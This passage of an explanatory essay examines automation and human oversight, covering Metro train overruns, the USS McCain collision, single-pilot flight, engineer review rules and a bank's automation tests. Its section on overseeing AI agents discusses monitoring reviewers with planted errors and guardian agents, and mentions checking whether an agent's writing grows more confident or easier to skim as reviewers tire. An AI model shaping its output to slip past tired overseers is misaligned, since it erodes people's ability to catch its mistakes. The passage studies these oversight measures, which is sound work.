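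Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, replied that overruns were a reliability issue, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). Trains had stopped correctly 99.97% of the time, and as far as Metro knew, no comparable railway counted overruns as safety events. An overrun is much less dangerous than passing a red signal, but the delay gave Metro time to find causes that the high success rate had obscured. Almost a quarter of the Red Line's overruns happened at one station, where some trains falsely detected a stopping marker.

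The commission approved the remaining lines in stages. The Green and Yellow Lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line, and the commission's engineer partly credited lessons from the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). Metro also responded to an operator error by taking away a control, disabling a button that let drivers cancel a station stop because they had sometimes misused it.

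Overruns remained common. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same period of 2024. By June 2026, the average was 7.5 a day, or roughly one in every 5,000 stops, based on about 1.15 million stops a month.

Drivers still operate trains by hand in bad weather and some other situations, according to Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. Bainbridge would have expected this to become harder for them as they lose daily practice. The number of trains passing red signals, in any mode of operation, may be a warning sign. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) lists 14 cases in 2024 and 11 in 2025, while WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard September 7 2026* (2026) lists nine in the first few months of 2026. If Metro's record for automatic trains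 is correct, people were driving in all nine cases. But these numbers are small, and seven of the 11 cases in 2025 were in rail yards, so they do not establish that drivers are losing skill.

Lukert (2025), in *Even more automation could be coming to Metro*, reports that Metro plans to study more automation and to test platform doors at one station.

### A destroyer's throttles, a second pilot and senior engineers

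In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain had ordered the crew to split steering and speed control between two consoles. A sailor who was meant to transfer only speed control to the second console accidentally transferred steering too, and the crew thought the steering had failed. Another sailor tried to slow the ship, but the touchscreen throttles were not linked, so only one propeller slowed and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

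The NTSB criticised the touchscreens because a sailor could not feel that the two throttles were in different positions. In 2019, after crews had also complained about them, the US Navy announced that it would install physical throttles on destroyers with this type of bridge, starting in 2020. The change restored the kind of feedback that Norman wanted, but it did not lower the level of automation, since a sailor sets the speed with either kind of throttle. The NTSB also blamed poor training and procedures, which a new throttle would not fix. Such collisions are so rare that a few years without one would not show how much the change helped.

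EASA had to decide, before any accident had happened, whether one pilot could fly the cruise while the other rested. Manufacturers had proposed this, with more automation to support the pilot at the controls. In 2025, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty in current cockpits. The problems included fatigue, the time a resting pilot needs to wake up fully, and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes. Airlines still pay for the second pilot, though EASA could reach a different conclusion if cockpits improve.

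The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon disputed the report's account of the outages, saying that only one involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. The report is therefore weak evidence that Amazon answered an AI failure with more human review.

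Such a rule could take up a lot of senior engineers' time in any company. Suppose a senior engineer checks the work of eight colleagues, each of whom makes ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 15 minutes per change, checking takes 20 hours a week. If AI doubles the number of changes, checking takes 40 hours, which leaves the engineer no time for other work.

### Designing work so that people can step in

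Organisations can also design work so that operators are better able to intervene, for example by having the person and the machine do overlapping tasks. Under train protection systems, drivers still stop at red signals themselves, so they stay in practice.

Overlap also requires controls that let a person change part of what the machine is doing. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car. A driver who sees children approaching could pause it, and one who wants to protect the soil around a tree could steer briefly or make the car turn earlier. The car then resumes parking automatically, so the driver cannot forget to switch it back on. A control like this might have let the King Air pilots change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland. Herrmann illustrates the idea with examples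 but does not test whether people intervene better with such controls.

Regular manual practice is the most familiar alternative to more automation, but organisations need to choose what people practise. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that airlines should spend less practice time on ordinary hand-flown approaches and more on keeping track of the aircraft's position without the flight computer.

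Instructors can also remove information during a drill, for example by blanking a display, giving every airspeed indicator the same false reading or cutting off the radio halfway through. Waymo could practise a blackout with its assistants by sending them several times the usual number of requests while the phone line to the depot is down. These drills test how operators cope when the conditions their procedures depend on fail, which exercises with working instruments leave out.

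Spare staff help when many requests arrive at once, as long as the event that caused the requests does not affect the staff too. A robotaxi company could keep trained office staff on call, but a citywide blackout might leave them without power or a way to get to work. Keeping the reserve in another city would help avoid this. FLEX similarly stores some equipment far from the plants. Companies could share one reserve to save money, but in a blackout they would all need it at once.

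Automation can also degrade gradually, by handing over part of the work or slowing down before it stops. During a test of new software in November 2025, a Metro train detected that its distance from the stopping point was wrong and halted. The driver pressed a restart button, and the train entered the station at about 5 mph and stopped in the right place. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 could similarly have warned the crew as it used more and more force to keep the aircraft level. But a system may keep running in a weakened state for so long that the operator has a worse problem to deal with when taking over.

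#### Deciding which jobs to keep

A company could also estimate these losses before it automates a job. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a series of tests for this at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. A job must first offer a net benefit of at least 15% from automation. The company then scores it from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost know-how, lower resilience, regulation and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them means that a person should keep a role. The score for lost know-how is:

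0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

Here *κ* is how fully written rules can capture the work, *IR* is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and *CM* is how critical the work is. Suppose the delivery company rates its dispatchers' work at *κ* = 0.5, *IR* = 0.7 and *CM* = 0.9. The score is 0.20 + 0.21 + 0.27 = 0.68, so the job passes this test. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the score would be 0.72 and the company would keep the dispatchers.

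Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by consensus within their laboratory and applied the tests only to simplified examples. They report that single-test results are robust to changes in the weights, but this would not help with a borderline job like the dispatchers'. Usefully, the score for lost know-how rises by 0.03 a year as people get less practice. The dispatchers would reach 0.71 after one year, so the company would have to reconsider.

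The protocol also warns a company when machines account for 80% or more of the working time in a process, unless regulations require a person somewhere in that process. This exception is risky because a person who is legally required to approve decisions may still be too tired or too removed from the process to catch a mistake.

### Remedies for overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies for the decline in human oversight of AI agents. Their paper does not test any of them, but other research supports some.

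| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before approving | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's | Tested with AI advice, where it reduced over-reliance but people disliked it |
| Ask for fewer, better decisions | The user reviews a batch of related changes together | Indirect: Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than single actions |
| Monitor the overseer | The company plants known errors and records who catches them | Anthropic's test shows that this can reveal lapses, but not that it prevents them |
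| Train and practise | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Indirect, mostly from pilots |
| Change the workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shorter shifts | Tested in other monitoring jobs, but little evidence for agents |
| Change the role | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Reasonable, but untested for agents |

The evidence for the first remedy comes mainly from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. The experiment does not show that the method would keep working after hundreds of requests. The two remedies that Mitchell and colleagues present as new are the least tested. One tracks whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired.

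Planted errors are more practical, but a company needs several to learn much about one person. If an alert reviewer catches 80% of them and a tired reviewer catches 40%, the alert one would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, and the tired one about 22%. If one request in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to handle about 300 requests to see three. Anthropic's testers were already catching fewer dangerous commands after 50, so this check would often come too late to stop a tired person that day. It could still show which shifts are too long.

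Some of these remedies would add automation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automatic checks before human review, and "guardian agents" that detect signs of poor oversight and alert the user. A guardian agent could help, but it would be another system that people might trust too much. Monitoring also puts staff at risk, because an employer could use records of missed errors to judge their performance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully.

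### The risks of practice and extra reviewers

Manual work is meant to prevent accidents, but it can also cause them. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station November 14 2024* (2025) reports that two Metro drivers, one after the other, carried passengers without noticing that the train's automatic protection was switched off. One of them drove the full length of the Blue Line. Metro's drivers had been driving manually for 15 years, so regular practice had not made these two check that the protection was on.

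Training can also teach the wrong response. In 2001, the copilot of American Airlines 587 reacted to turbulence from another aircraft with excessive rudder movements, which broke off the tail fin and caused a crash that killed 265 people. The NTSB found that the airline's simulator training could have given him an exaggerated idea of the danger and encouraged aggressive use of the controls. To address this, the FAA's 2013 rule requires instructors to learn the limits of their simulators and to teach early, gentler corrections with the main controls.

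The plant from the earlier model shows when practice is worth the risk. With automation, its operators face ten emergencies in 100,000 hours and recover from 60% of them, which leaves four accidents. Suppose they spend 5% of the time running the plant by hand, and this raises their recovery rate in the other 95% to 70%. During practice, they face emergencies ten times as often, the same rate as before automation.

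| Type of practice | Share of emergencies they recover from during practice | Total accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 |
| On the real plant, well prepared | 95% | 3.1 |
| On the real plant, somewhat rusty | 80% | 3.9 |
| On the real plant, very rusty | 70% | 4.4 |
| In a simulator only | No real emergencies | 3.0 |

Practice on the real plant therefore works best if operators start before their skills have faded much. Operators who are already rusty are better off starting in a simulator, which has the best result in the table because mistakes there hurt nobody. The table is based on the assumption that simulator practice helps as much as practice on the real plant, but the experiments with surprised pilots give some reason to doubt this.

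The risk of practice can be small if organisations choose the right moments. The pilots in the 747 simulator handled ordinary arrivals and approaches well by hand, so an airline could schedule hand-flying on quiet arrivals in good weather and leave harder exercises to the simulator. The FAA's rule adds only two hours of classroom time when a pilot qualifies and 30 minutes in later training, plus time in the simulator.

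The case for adding reviewers is weaker. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest changes with written human review took days, and Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that its automatic reviewer had missed. A second reviewer who is tired or has already seen the first one's verdict may add delay and catch very little. Companies can reduce the delay by using people only for changes that could do serious harm, and make the reviewer more independent by hiding the machine's verdict until the person has decided. They could test this fairly easily by planting errors in both arrangements and comparing how many of them people catch and how long they take.
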